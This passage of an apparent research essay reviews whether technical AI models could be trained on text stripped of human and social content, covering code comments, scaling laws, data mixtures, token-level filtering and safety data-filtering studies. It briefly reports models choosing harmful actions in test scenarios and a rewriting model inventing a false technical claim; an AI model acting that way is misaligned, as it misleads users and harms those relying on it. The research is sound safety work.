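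A companion dataset for mathematics came closer to removing social content. The rewriting model was instructed to cut website headers, privacy notices and the timestamps on users' questions and answers, but also to restore missing context and set out each solution in clear steps. After training on the result, Llama 3.1 gained 12.4 points on school word problems and 7.6 on competition problems. The improved solutions, rather than the removal of social content, could account for all of these gains.

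Rewriting could suit the safety proposal better than deletion, because a rewriter can separate two facts that share a sentence. Given the invoice function, it might produce this (again an invented example):

```python
def approve_invoice(invoice, employee, manager):
    """Return True if the invoice has the approvals it needs.

    Invoices of 5,000 or more need approval from two different people.
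    The tax check is not implemented.
    """
```

The new version keeps only the warning about the tax check from the old comment. But it states in plain English the rule about two people, which a reader previously had to work out from the code. A rewriter that aims for clear code will tend to do this, and would also change abbreviations like `emp` and `mgr` to `employee` and `manager`. The kind of rewriting that raised coding scores therefore removes some human content while making other human content more explicit. A developer who wanted a different result would have to give the rewriter different instructions, and Fujii and colleagues' gains might not carry over.

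A rewriter can also make things up. Song and colleagues show a language model's failed attempt to comment on a short solution to "Save the Prisoner", a puzzle about handing out sweets around a circle. The programmer had noted, "this is too slow". The model wrote about prisoners waiting for their execution and invented a reason why the code was slow, turning an honest remark about the programmer's own work into a false technical statement. Vitale and colleagues tested comments written from faulty code, and their results suggest that inaccurate comments are at best useless to a model.

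### Explanatory comments and comments about people

All six studies either group comments together or divide them by form or technical purpose. None removed only the comments about people and kept the explanatory ones, so the studies can't show directly what social comments contribute to coding ability.

The studies do contain some real comments of a social kind, which show why it would be hard to remove them cleanly:

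| Comment | What it tells about people | What it tells about the code |
|---|---|---|
| "UCF Senior Design 2017-18", "Group 38" | Students wrote the file for a course | Its age |
| "this is too slow" | The programmer wasn't satisfied | The algorithm needs replacing |
| "Argh!!! This method is WRONG!" | Somebody was exasperated | The method has a fault |
| "The implementation is awesome." | Somebody was proud, or joking | Nothing |

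The first comment comes from the sample file in Uchiyama and colleagues' study. According to another comment further down, the program shrinks images more than 1,000 pixels high, but the code checks their width. Deleting all the comments removes both the mention of the student group and the clue that the code may be wrong.

Vitale and colleagues came closest to judging purely social comments. In the classification they use, the example for the leftover category is "The implementation is awesome". They assume that such remarks are noise that hardly helps with fixing bugs, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. Following common practice in the field, they had also discarded about 20,000 methods with notes such as TODO or FIXME beforehand. Every version of their data therefore lacked the admissions of unfinished work that reveal most about programmers under pressure.

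In Song and colleagues' results, deleting all comments lowered the HumanEval score by one problem at the first attempt and by about five points with ten attempts. Deleting only the social comments should usually lower it less, since they are a small share of all comments and explain less. This rough estimate assumes that technical warnings stay in place, and it applies only to short, self-contained exercises. A HumanEval problem comes with its own description and involves no history, colleagues or unreliable suppliers, so a model can solve it without the knowledge that social comments carry.

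Some comments explain code by recording what a person intended, and that intention can determine whether the code has a bug. Vitale and colleagues give the example of a program that sorts a list so that capital letters come first. The same code is correct if somebody wanted that order and faulty if they wanted capitalization ignored, and a comment stating the intention settles which it is. A filter strict enough to remove every trace of human purpose would remove the comments that were most useful for repair.

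A direct test would train models for the same amount on at least four versions of the same code: the original, one without social comments, one without an equal quantity of explanatory comments, and one in which a rewriter has cut only the social part of mixed comments. Besides short exercises, the tests would have to include maintenance work, such as finding a check that somebody postponed or explaining why a strange line must stay. Removing social comments would probably make no detectable difference on HumanEval. If they matter to technical ability, the loss is more likely to appear in maintenance, where the reason for a piece of code is often something that happened between people.

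## Whether technical ability needs other kinds of text

Besides editing comments and names, the safety proposal would drop whole kinds of text, such as novels, news, encyclopedias and ordinary web pages, which supply most of what general language models learn from. *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) lists the contents of three recent public training mixtures. Web pages make up between 77% and 93% of each, and code and mathematics together 15% or less.

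A developer who kept only the technical part of the training data would have less text to train on and would lose whatever a model learns from prose that also helps with programming. Researchers have mostly studied these losses with scaling laws.

### How a scaling law works

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from the model's size and the amount of text it trains on. (A lower loss means better predictions.) Researchers train many small models, fit the formula to their losses, and use it to estimate what a larger model would do, because few of them can afford repeated experiments at full size. The best-known form takes its name from Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022:

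L(N, D) = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain no matter how large N and D became. The other two terms shrink as the model and the corpus grow, and the exponents a and b determine how quickly.

Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained 117 models on public GitHub code. The models had between 0.2 and 3.8 billion parameters and trained on 2 to 128 billion tokens. Fitting the formula to their losses gave

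L(N, D) = 0.2193 + 534.4 / N^0.4853 + 76.07 / D^0.2983

For a model with one billion parameters and ten billion tokens of code, the three terms are about 0.219, 0.023 and 0.079, which add up to a loss of 0.321. Doubling the code cuts the last term by 19% and lowers the loss to 0.307. Doubling the parameters instead lowers it only to 0.315.

Luo and colleagues also fitted a newer formula, in which the value of extra data depends on model size, and it predicted the losses slightly better. They then trained three more models with the same large compute budget, divided differently between parameters and data.

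| Tokens of code per parameter | Loss on unseen code |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2568 |
| 150 | 0.2538 |
| 424 | 0.2585 |

The usual recommendation for prose is twenty tokens per parameter, so at this budget a model of a given size needed several times as much text for code. Luo and colleagues think this is because programs reuse the same patterns so often that a model must train on a huge number of tokens to encounter anything new.

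A developer who trained on technical material alone would run short of text sooner than one who also used other kinds. The GitHub corpus held about 896 billion tokens after cleaning and balancing. At 150 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with about six billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the best ratio of tokens to parameters rises with the computing budget. The developer could add papers and forums or train on the code several times, but the shortage is still a practical reason to use other text, even if that text teaches nothing about programming.

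### Adding prose to code

Developers have often trained coding models on a lot of prose as well as code. Meta built Code Llama (2023) on Llama 2, and Alibaba built Qwen2.5-Coder (2024) on a general model of its own, so both models had trained on a lot of ordinary text before they specialised in code. BigCode instead trained StarCoder from scratch on a corpus that was mostly code. These models differ in too many other ways for a comparison to show what the prose contributed.

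Luo and colleagues tested directly whether prose helps a model predict code. They repeated all 117 runs twice, once with 70% code and 30% prose and once with those shares reversed. They matched models by tokens of code alone, so a model trained on seven billion tokens of code and three billion of prose was compared with one trained on seven billion tokens of code and nothing else. If prose helped, the mixed model should have predicted code better.

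| Model size | 70% code, 30% prose | 30% code, 70% prose |
|---|---|---|
| 31.6 million parameters | Better than code alone until nearly 300 tokens of code per parameter | Better only below about 40 |
| 173 million | Advantage almost gone | Advantage almost gone |
| 940 million | Worse at every ratio | Worse at every ratio |

Their explanation is that a small model trained on little code can't learn good general patterns from the code alone, and prose supplies some knowledge that carries over. A larger model learns these patterns from the code, so prose only shifts its training away from the kind of text it will have to predict.

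The first two rows of the table are less certain than the third. The smallest model that Luo and colleagues trained had about 200 million parameters, so the results for 31.6 and 173 million are extrapolated from the fitted curves. The claim that prose helps very small models depends on these extrapolations. The result for 940 million parameters, the only one that favours the safety proposal, is well inside the range they tested.

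But it favours a fairly weak version of the proposal. "Code alone" here meant GitHub files with their comments, names and messages still in place, so these models had a lot of English to learn from, unlike the ones Uchiyama and colleagues trained on random names. Luo and colleagues also measured how well each model predicted 6.3 million tokens of a company's internal code, not how well it solved problems or followed instructions. A model might predict code slightly less well because it was also trained on prose, and still be much better at working out what a user wants.

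### Sorting the text into eight kinds

Prose is a very broad category. Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, divide training text into eight domains: books, code, encyclopedias, law, mathematics, question-and-answer sites, science and the web. They collected 52 open models whose makers had documented their training mixtures, with sizes from 70 million to 20 billion parameters, and scored them on eleven tests. For each test, they fitted a scaling law with an extra factor:

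L = E + A / N^a + (B / D^b) × Π (u_k × D)^(−γ_k × u_k)

The symbol Π means multiplying over all eight domains, and u_k is the share of the training text that comes from domain k. The new number, γ_k, is the domain's coefficient. Collecting all the powers of D gives the exponent on the data as

b + Σ u_k × γ_k

A domain with a positive coefficient makes the loss fall faster as data is added, and a domain with a negative one makes it fall more slowly, in proportion to its share of the mixture. These are the coefficients for three of the tests (HumanEval is the set of short programming problems from the previous section):

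| Domain | HumanEval | School maths problems | Following written instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +1.34 | +0.67 | +0.31 |
| Code | +0.47 | +0.19 | +0.88 |
| Question-and-answer sites | +0.05 | −0.02 | +0.14 |
| Science | −0.08 | −0.01 | −0.22 |
| Web | −0.45 | −0.23 | −0.09 |
| Encyclopedias | −0.69 | +0.24 | −0.10 |
| Books | −0.90 | −0.67 | −0.32 |

If a developer moves a tenth of the mixture from books to code, the exponent on HumanEval rises by 0.1 × (0.47 + 0.90), or about 0.14. With an invented starting exponent of 0.30, doubling the data would cut the data term by 19% before the change and 26% after it. The coefficients for MBPP are similar, at +1.44 for mathematics and +0.59 for code.

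Some of the 52 models came from a project called DataDecide, which trained otherwise similar models with certain kinds of text left out. Leaving out code reduced the data exponent on HumanEval from 0.45 to 0.18. Each doubling of the data therefore cuts the data term by 12% without code, compared with 27% with it.

On this evidence, a model meant for programming should train mainly on mathematics and code, and books and encyclopedias hinder it. This is close to the safety proposal, although Hamidieh and colleagues weren't considering safety.

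**Pairs of domains** can also be worth more together than separately. Hamidieh and colleagues fitted a second law in which a good pair has the same effect as extra tokens:

log D_effective = log D + Σ (γ_k + γ_m) × σ_km × s_km

The sum runs over pairs of domains, k and m. The number σ_km measures how well the two go together, and s_km depends on the scarcer of the two and is zero if either is missing. The largest σ_km was for code with science, at +2.55, followed by code with mathematics, at +2.40. Mathematics with books was the clearest negative pair.

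Science had almost no effect on HumanEval in the first table, so its value seems to come from its combination with code. Similar wording alone doesn't explain the benefit, since code and science score 0.31 on a measure of text similarity, while web pages and books score 0.50 and show no such benefit. A developer who kept code but removed scientific papers, perhaps because of their acknowledgements and persuasive framing, would lose whatever the combination adds.

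### A check with new models

Finished models can differ in many ways besides their training text, so Hamidieh and colleagues also trained small models. For each of three tests, they used the coefficients to predict the best and worst mixtures. The predicted best mixture for HumanEval was 50% mathematics and 40% code, with 2% from each of five other domains. The predicted worst was 50% books and 40% encyclopedias. A third mixture gave every domain an equal share.

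The scores below are in bits per byte, the amount of information a model needs to reproduce the correct answer, so lower is better.

| Test | Parameters | Predicted best | Equal shares | Predicted worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 30 million | 1.110 | 1.268 | 1.503 |
| HumanEval | 150 million | 0.721 | 0.868 | 1.058 |
| School maths | 30 million | 1.779 | 1.818 | 1.935 |
| School maths | 150 million | 1.402 | 1.643 | 1.591 |
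| Instructions | 30 million | 1.513 | 1.451 | 1.551 |
| Instructions | 150 million | 1.324 | 1.366 | 1.365 |

The predicted best mixture beat the predicted worst in all six comparisons, and by a wide margin on HumanEval. The equal mixture's results fit the predictions less well. It beat the predicted best mixture on instructions at the smaller size and lost to the predicted worst on school maths at the larger size. The coefficients seem to predict coding performance well, but the rest only roughly.

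The best mixture for HumanEval is also the closest to a technical corpus in any of these experiments, at 94% technical text if science and question-and-answer sites are counted. But the worst mixture had only 2% code and 2% mathematics, so the comparison mostly confirms that a model learns to program from technical text. It doesn't isolate the harm done by books, and no mixture left them out completely.

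There are other reasons for caution about the coefficients:

- The 52 mixtures don't vary independently. Two underlying directions account for 95% of the differences between them. One is the share of code, and the other is a bundle of books, science and law, which tend to rise and fall together. The coefficient for books may therefore reflect its companions.
- Mathematics never made up more than a few percent of the text in these 52 models. Its coefficient is the largest in the table, but it comes from a very narrow range of shares.
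- More than half of the models solved no HumanEval problem at all on the first attempt, which is why Hamidieh and colleagues scored them in bits per byte. That measure tracks actual success only moderately well (a rank correlation of −0.54 on HumanEval and −0.39 on MBPP).

Nobody sorted the domains by human content, and this limit also matters most for the safety proposal. A textbook on compilers and a novel both count as books. StackExchange, with all its social content, counts as question-and-answer text and has a slightly positive coefficient on HumanEval. The negative figure for books therefore doesn't show that text about people harms programming ability. The code included everything programmers had written in it, so its positive figure doesn't show that text without human content helps.

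### The cost outside programming

A model trained without prose may be worse at everything other than code, even if prose does little for its coding. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) trained a statistical model to predict the test scores of 92 open models, with up to 110 billion parameters, from their size, design and training text. Using design and training text as well as size reduced the average error in predicted HumanEval scores from 8.1 to 6.9 percentage points. They then examined how the share of code in the training text changed each prediction.

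Models trained on more code scored higher on HumanEval but lower on tests of language and common sense, such as guessing the last word of a passage. Scores on the language tests dropped once code exceeded 20% to 25% of the training mixture. Liu and colleagues suggest 15% to 25% code for a developer who wants both abilities, and about 8% for one who cares only about reasoning in ordinary language. Their own runs with 460-million-parameter models gave largely consistent results, although they stopped these runs a tenth of the way through the planned training.

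As with the 52 models, this is mostly a pattern among finished products, and a company making a coding model will neglect other skills for several reasons at once. Still, a technical corpus would be far above the range that Liu and colleagues recommend, so a developer should expect a real loss in ordinary language ability. Whether that is also a loss of technical ability depends on how much ordinary language the work involves.

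### When throwing text away becomes expensive

All these results come from models that are small compared with the best current ones, and the value of discarding text can change with scale. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) studied this with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Developers normally keep only a small part of it. One well-known recipe, DCLM-Baseline, first removes pages that are non-English, repetitive or otherwise look like junk, then keeps the pages a classifier rates highest.

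The researchers took a random sample of about 670 million tokens and made five filtered versions. The loosest filter kept 50% of the sample, and the strictest, the full DCLM recipe, kept 2.1%. They then trained models of different sizes on each version, repeating the text many times, and compared the lowest loss the models could reach on each version, regardless of how much compute it took.

With little computation, the unfiltered sample was the worst choice. For models with 330 million parameters or more, it eventually beat all five filtered versions. For a model with 15 million parameters, it showed no sign of ever overtaking most of them.

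In one test, they also shuffled the words of extra web pages and mixed these pages into the sample. The 330-million-parameter model did better with the shuffled pages than without them, except when there was eight times as much shuffled text as real text, and even then it might have done better with longer training. A shuffled page containing both "France" and "Paris" still suggests that the two are connected.

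Mohri and colleagues offer a simple mathematical picture of why size matters. Imagine a model that can represent only r independent patterns, and let σ₁, σ₂ and so on be the strengths of the patterns in its training data, strongest first. The lowest error it can reach is

σ²_(r+1) + σ²_(r+2) + … + noise

which is the total strength of the patterns it has no room for. Suppose code contains two patterns with strengths 5 and 3. A model with room for two learns both. If someone adds prose with a pattern of strength 4, the model keeps the 5 and the 4, drops the 3, and gets worse at code. A model with room for three learns everything, and the prose does no harm.

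How soon unfiltered text becomes better than filtered text depends on the size of the archive. For a model with one billion parameters, this took about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, but about ten passes through a sample of ten billion tokens. Extending the trend to 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl, Mohri and colleagues estimate that not filtering would become the best policy at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. They put the largest recent training runs at about 5 × 10²⁶, about 2,000 times less, and cite a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030. The estimate extrapolates the trend very far, and filtering for quality still helps in the meantime.

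Luo and colleagues found that extra text helps small code models and hinders larger ones, while Mohri and colleagues found the reverse for models trained on web text. The most likely explanation is the supply of good text. None of the code models had to repeat data, because even the largest run used well under the 896 billion tokens available. The web models trained on the same small sample repeatedly, until they could learn little more from the filtered versions. In both cases, other text helped when the most relevant text was scarce. A frontier developer who allowed only technical material would probably run short of it quickly, given how much code a large model can absorb.

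Nobody has yet run the web experiment on code, so this remains a guess. The web models' scores came from general and educational text, which resembles the discarded pages much more than a Java program does. The web filters also removed text that looked badly written, whatever its subject, while a safety filter would remove text about a forbidden subject. If the result does carry over to code, developers with more resources would give up more by adopting the safety proposal, and those with the most powerful systems would give up the most.

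### Training on text nobody wrote

Text generated by a program can also make up for a shortage of technical text, and it can be almost free of human content. For example, a theorem generator's output contains no references to deadlines, although it follows rules that a person chose.

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested synthetic pre-pretraining, a short stage before ordinary pretraining in which a model trains on artificial sequences that follow some abstract rule. Their main example was strings of matched brackets in which the pairs may cross, such as `( [ ( ] ) )`. This stage took 500 steps, or about a billion tokens. Ordinary pretraining then ran for 21 billion tokens, and for up to 100 billion in longer tests.

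They tried this with three sizes of model and four training mixtures, and scored the models on ten tests of reading, science questions, common sense and word prediction. The average score rose by at least 0.6 points in 9 of the 12 combinations. A warm-up of the same length on ordinary text made little difference, so the brackets must have helped. The bracket warm-up saved a model with three billion parameters at least 21 billion tokens of later training, and the benefit was smaller at seven billion parameters.

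Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the warm-up made models better at finding and repeating something from much earlier in a text, which matching a bracket also requires. They found little support for earlier researchers' belief that brackets teach a model something like grammar. Artificial text can teach a useful skill, but the choice of task matters a great deal. With a different artificial task, in which the model only had to delete duplicates, average scores fell by 7.2 points.

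The most interesting result for the safety proposal came from removing the web pages from one mixture, which left 82% code and 18% mathematics. The benefit of the warm-up fell from 1.9 points to 0.2, which is well within the normal variation between measurements. Yamaguchi and colleagues treat this as an extreme case, far from any practical mixture, but it is roughly the corpus envisioned in the safety proposal.

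The result has at least two possible explanations. Code is full of brackets and of names defined hundreds of lines earlier, so training on code alone may provide enough practice without a warm-up. Alternatively, the tests may have missed the benefit, since all ten use ordinary English and are unlikely to reveal a skill in a model trained without web text. A coding test would help decide between these explanations, but the ten tests didn't include one. Each configuration was also run only once, apart from a few repeats at one setting.

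### Success with a checkable answer

Some systems use artificial text for much more than a warm-up. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) solves olympiad geometry problems, and its language model learned from about 100 million program-generated proofs and no human solutions. The program drew random figures, worked out what followed from them and recorded the steps. The language model learned from these records to suggest extra points and lines, and a rule-based program completed the deductions. People still had to translate the olympiad problems into the system's formal language.

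AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for a wider range of olympiad mathematics, used far more human material. DeepMind pretrained its language model on code and mathematical text, then trained it on proofs people had written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The model then practised on millions of formal problems that another model had translated from ones people wrote. Lean checked the answers without human judgement, but people had decided what was worth proving and had shown how proofs usually go.

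AlphaGeometry is the stronger but narrower example of technical ability without human prose. It fits what Shah conceded about some areas of science, but doesn't settle his bet with Garrabrant about science in general. Geometry suits this kind of training because a program can produce endless problems and tell for certain whether an answer is right, which it can't do for a question like whether a hospital's booking system is convenient.

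### Requirements written by people

Most programming starts with a request that somebody wrote for somebody else. Take an invented one, for the invoice system from the first section:

> Managers should be able to approve invoices from their phones, but not their own, and Finance wants to hear about anything odd.

A reader who knows why companies control spending will take "their own" to mean invoices the managers submitted themselves, though the grammar also allows it to mean their own phones. "Anything odd" is harder to interpret. It might cover a supplier nobody has heard of, or five invoices of 4,999 in one week, each just below the amount that requires a second person's approval. To write this check, a programmer has to imagine what a dishonest or careless colleague would do.

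None of the experiments described above measures this skill. HumanEval comes closest, but its short descriptions state exactly what the function should return. Code had the largest positive coefficient on the test of written instructions that Hamidieh and colleagues used, but this is poor evidence that a model can learn to understand requests from code alone. The gap between the best and worst mixtures on that test was about 0.04 bits per byte at both sizes, roughly a tenth of the gap on HumanEval.

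Under Kumar and Garrabrant's remedy, people would first turn each request into precise rules. The model would then receive a rule such as "reject if approver = submitter", which requires no judgment about dishonesty. This is practical for a proof or a sorting routine. For business software, writing the rules is often most of the work, and no automatic check will catch a mistake in translating the request into rules.

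Alternatively, the model could learn from technical sources how to interpret requests. Issue trackers contain many requests and arguments about what they meant, and manuals describe what finished software should do for its users. A developer who keeps these sources may be able to drop novels and news without making the model much worse at everyday programming. But issue trackers and manuals are also among the technical sources with the most information about people, so the developer would need a filter that removes the social content and leaves the requirements understandable.

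## How precisely filters can separate mixed content

Most existing filters can't cut the social content out of an issue tracker, because they accept or reject whole documents. In this method, called document filtering, a classifier scores each page, source file or forum thread, and the developer discards everything above a chosen threshold. Token filtering scores every token separately, so a developer can cut half a sentence and keep the rest.

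A document filter can only keep or discard the whole file containing the invoice function, including the comment about the client and the deadline. A token filter could keep the warning in that comment and cut everything after "tax check".

Cutting such short fragments is worthwhile only if models learn from them, and there is some evidence that they do. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) describe a surprising result from 2019, when Radford and others trained GPT-2 on English documents. Some of these documents contained scraps of French, such as a speaker's interjection, "Je ne suis pas un imbecile". The model learned basic French from the scraps, which the researchers could elicit with a suitable prompt. A document filter for French would have had to keep most of these pages, including their French, or discard a lot of English.

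### Labelling every token

Rathi and Radford wanted to know whether filtering can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, but the models they could train were too weak to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge instead. Of the knowledge they wanted the model to keep, biology was most at risk because it overlaps with medicine. They trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

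They counted symptoms, treatments, drugs, medical devices, human physiology and disease as medicine. They left out psychology and psychiatry, public health, health policy, childcare and casual mentions of the body. The boundary mostly follows the topics in the medical exams they planned to use as tests.

Nobody had a large body of text with the medical tokens marked, so Rathi and Radford produced the labels with a sparse autoencoder. When a language model reads a token, its internal state is a list of thousands of numbers, and a single number rarely means anything on its own. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to represent this list as a combination of a few features from a large set, and to rebuild the original list from them. Because only a few features can be active at once, many of them come to match something a person can name. Rathi and Radford used an existing autoencoder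 with about 16,000 features, built for Google's Gemma 2 model. One of its features responds to health information in general, and another to research on a single drug.

The labelling had three steps:

1. One language model wrote a description of each feature, and a stronger one judged which descriptions were medical. After dropping features whose descriptions fitted badly, Rathi and Radford had 600 medical features.
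2. They labelled a token medical if at least two of these features responded to it very strongly (four standard deviations above their average).
3. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one medical feature at all, and repeated this until nothing changed. The whole phrase "insert the catheter" could then count as medical, as well as "catheter" itself.

Running a nine-billion-parameter model and its autoencoder over an entire corpus would take too much compute, so Rathi and Radford labelled a sample and used it to train a classifier that takes little compute to run. They joined the internal states of two small language models at each token, one reading left to right and the other right to left. The classifier is a weighted sum of those numbers. It needs both directions because "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program, and the words that show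 which meaning is intended may come later in the sentence. The final version scored an F1 of 0.894 on web pages held back for testing, compared with 0.812 for a classifier built on ModernBERT-large, a bigger general-purpose model.

The token classifier found medical tokens in about 77% of the documents. A document classifier trained for comparison flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were labeled medical. So the document filter left medical text in the documents it kept, and half of the tokens it removed were not medical.

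### Masking a token and hiding it

Rathi and Radford tried two ways of dealing with a flagged token. **Loss masking** leaves the token in the text but ignores the model's attempt to predict it. The training loss becomes

loss = −Σ m_t × log P(token t | earlier tokens)

where m_t is 0 for a flagged token and 1 for any other. The model still reads "catheter" as context for the words that follow, but it gets no practice at producing the word. In **removal**, a neutral marker also replaces the token, so the model never reads it.

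Masking keeps the text coherent, but a model may learn something about a flagged word from how it helps to predict the next one. Removal closes that route and leaves holes. An article can survive a few holes, but code often can't. If a filter for human content hid the two approvers in the invoice function, the model would see this:

```python
def approve_invoice(invoice, ____, ____):
    if invoice.total < 5000:
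        return ____.approve(invoice)
    if ____ == ____:
        return False
    return ____.approve(invoice) and ____.approve(invoice)
```

A reader can no longer link each blank to a particular approver. Uchiyama and colleagues destroyed the same kind of link by scrambling names. Consistent replacement names would preserve the link, but Rathi and Radford had no reason to try them on medical prose.

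### What filtering removed and what it left

Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters and measured how well each predicted medical text. They express the result as a compute slowdown:

slowdown = compute used by the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model would need for the same loss

For the largest model, removal caused a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. Both slowdowns grew with model size, so filtering was more effective on larger models.

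Loss falls slowly as compute rises, roughly in proportion to compute raised to a small negative power, so a 7,000-fold slowdown doesn't make a model 7,000 times worse at medicine. If the exponent were −0.05, for example, a slowdown of 7,000 would correspond to a loss 56% higher (7,000^0.05 ≈ 1.56), and a slowdown of 30 to a loss 19% higher. Rathi and Radford probably got the ratio of 7,000 by extending the trend for unfiltered models below the smallest one they trained. When developers lengthen training in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of the size, so their largest model used less than 900 times as much compute as their smallest.

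Exam questions are easier to interpret. The filtered models did about as well as guessing on two sets of medical multiple-choice questions, from Indian entrance exams and the US licensing exam. They also wrote much worse answers to common health questions. Rathi and Radford report that correctness, as graded by a language model, fell tenfold after token filtering in one place and up to twentyfold in another. When asked how adults get botulism, a form of food poisoning, a model trained with masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

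Token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology questions and had no visible effect on other sciences or non-science subjects. Answers to general instructions got very slightly worse, though that comparison comes from a single run. In another set of tests, Rathi and Radford varied the share of tokens they filtered from 3% to 50%. When token and document filtering damaged medical prediction equally, token filtering consistently did less damage to biology.

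Filtering also had to start early. Masking that began only after 40% of training was about ten times less effective, so a developer can't expect to train on everything and then filter near the end.

### When the labels are wrong

Even the best classifier disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on about 11% of tokens. To see how much errors matter, Rathi and Radford flipped the classifier's decisions at random and trained new models on the result. If the classifier is right with probability a and a decision flips with probability r, the new error rate is

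error = 1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

With a = 0.89, flipping 5% of the decisions raises the error rate from 11% to about 15%. Increases of this size made filtering much less effective, but once the labels were bad, further errors made little difference.

A developer with a poor classifier can partly compensate by lowering the threshold so that the filter removes anything faintly medical. This catches nearly all of the medical text along with much harmless text, but a large enough model can still learn the harmless subjects from what is left. Rathi and Radford found that this worked better as models grew, though the aggressive filters also lowered performance overall. The loss in performance would probably be greater for code, since Luo and colleagues found that code models need more text for their size.

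Rough labels were less of a problem than random errors. A token classifier trained on labels for whole sentences or documents was only slightly worse than one trained on token labels. In another test, small classifiers labelled the text used to train larger ones. The larger token classifier outperformed the small one, but the larger document classifier did worse than the small one. Someone building a filter for human content could therefore start with fairly crude labels, as long as they are correct on average.

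### Three filters for whole documents

The other main filtering experiments remove entire documents. For *Deep Ignorance*, the bioweapons study mentioned earlier, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) had a language model compile a list of key terms from 24,453 scientific documents. Their pipeline kept any training document with fewer than two of these terms and used a classifier to check the rest. For the main stage of pretraining, they skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms, which was 8.42% of documents.

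In a later stage, the keyword list alone removed 9.36% of documents, and adding the classifier reduced this to 4.96%. The classifier therefore classified as acceptable nearly half of the documents the keywords caught.

The filtered models, which had 6.9 billion parameters, scored at chance on questions about dangerous biology when they had to rate each answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss on general tests of knowledge, common sense and word prediction. They also tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on 300 million tokens of relevant text, and the models resisted this far longer than models with safeguards added after pretraining. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information in its prompt.

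Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report a similar experiment at Anthropic, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their filter lowered accuracy on harmful questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost a third of its advantage over guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 33%

At the chosen threshold, tests showed no significant drop in general knowledge, prose, code, mathematics, or ordinary chemistry and biology. Mathematics scores rose and fell as the threshold changed, which looks like noise. Chemistry and biology scores dropped most when the filter was too aggressive.

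Chen and colleagues also compared several classifiers, testing them on documents written by a language model because they had no labeled real ones. A large model following written instructions did best, with an F1 of 0.96. But when they added it as a second stage to their filter for real training text, the model trained on the filtered text scored slightly higher on harmful questions. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones. A filter for human content could easily fail in the same way, because an invented complaint about a deadline tends to be much more obvious than a real one.

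In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) filtered out text about AI. They suspected that a model trained on many stories of treacherous machines learns to expect treachery from an AI assistant, and then behaves accordingly. Their keyword lists covered both general discussion of AI and hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The lists flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data, which the researchers replaced by repeating documents from the remaining text.

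Tice and colleagues then gave the models scenarios with one acceptable action and one harmful but tempting action. Before any further training, the unfiltered model chose the harmful action 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%. After further training to follow instructions, the filtered model averaged 0.48 on seven ability tests and the unfiltered model 0.49. The biggest fall was on a test of spelling and characters, from 0.33 to 0.28. They trained each model only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

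| Study | Text removed | Effect on the target | Cost elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford | Medicine, by token | Medical exams near guessing | Biology slightly lower, other subjects unchanged |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biological threats, by document | Near guessing on the harder test format | None observed on general tests |
| Chen and colleagues | Weapons, by document | A third of the advantage over guessing lost | None significant at the chosen threshold |
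| Tice and colleagues | Discussion of AI, by document | Harmful choices down from 45% to 31% | Average down from 0.49 to 0.48 |

These losses are small, but little of the testing involved programming. Chen and colleagues did measure how well their models predicted code, but a filter for weapons content removes very little that a programmer needs.

### Technical text that ordinary filters discard

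Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows that the usual rules for removing junk from web text can also remove most technical material. Reflection AI pretrained its Beam model on 23.8 trillion tokens, counting repeats, including collections of web pages on science, code and mathematics. As a check, it ran a standard set of rules over these collections at their usual settings. The rules would have removed between 80% and 88% of the tokens in each collection, or about 1.8 trillion tokens in total, which is 13% of all the distinct text in the mixture. Reflection AI didn't train a model on the reduced text, so it didn't measure how losing this material would affect a model's ability.

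To avoid the loss, it sorted pages by subject first and then chose separate rules for each subject. It judged a rule by how much the average quality of the text improved for each unit of text removed:

efficiency = (average quality of kept text − average quality before) / share of tokens removed

If a rule removes 20% of the tokens and raises the average quality rating from 2.0 to 2.3, its efficiency is the gain of 0.3 divided by the 0.2 removed, or 1.5. Deleting pages at random has an efficiency of zero on average. A safety team could use the same measure but rate pages on how free they are of human content instead of on quality. It would probably find that a rule that works well on forum threads works badly on source code.

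Reflection AI's results also suggest that it is hard to agree on a loosely defined label. It tested two popular public classifiers on a small set of pages that its staff had marked as good or bad. Each score was the chance that a classifier would rank a random good page above a random bad one, so guessing would score 0.5. The two classifiers scored 0.65 and 0.52 on these pages, which Reflection AI had picked to be difficult, and only 0.60 and 0.66 on an ordinary sample. Reflection AI's own classifier scored above 0.9 on both, as expected, because it was trained to copy Reflection AI's idea of quality.

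### A trillion tokens

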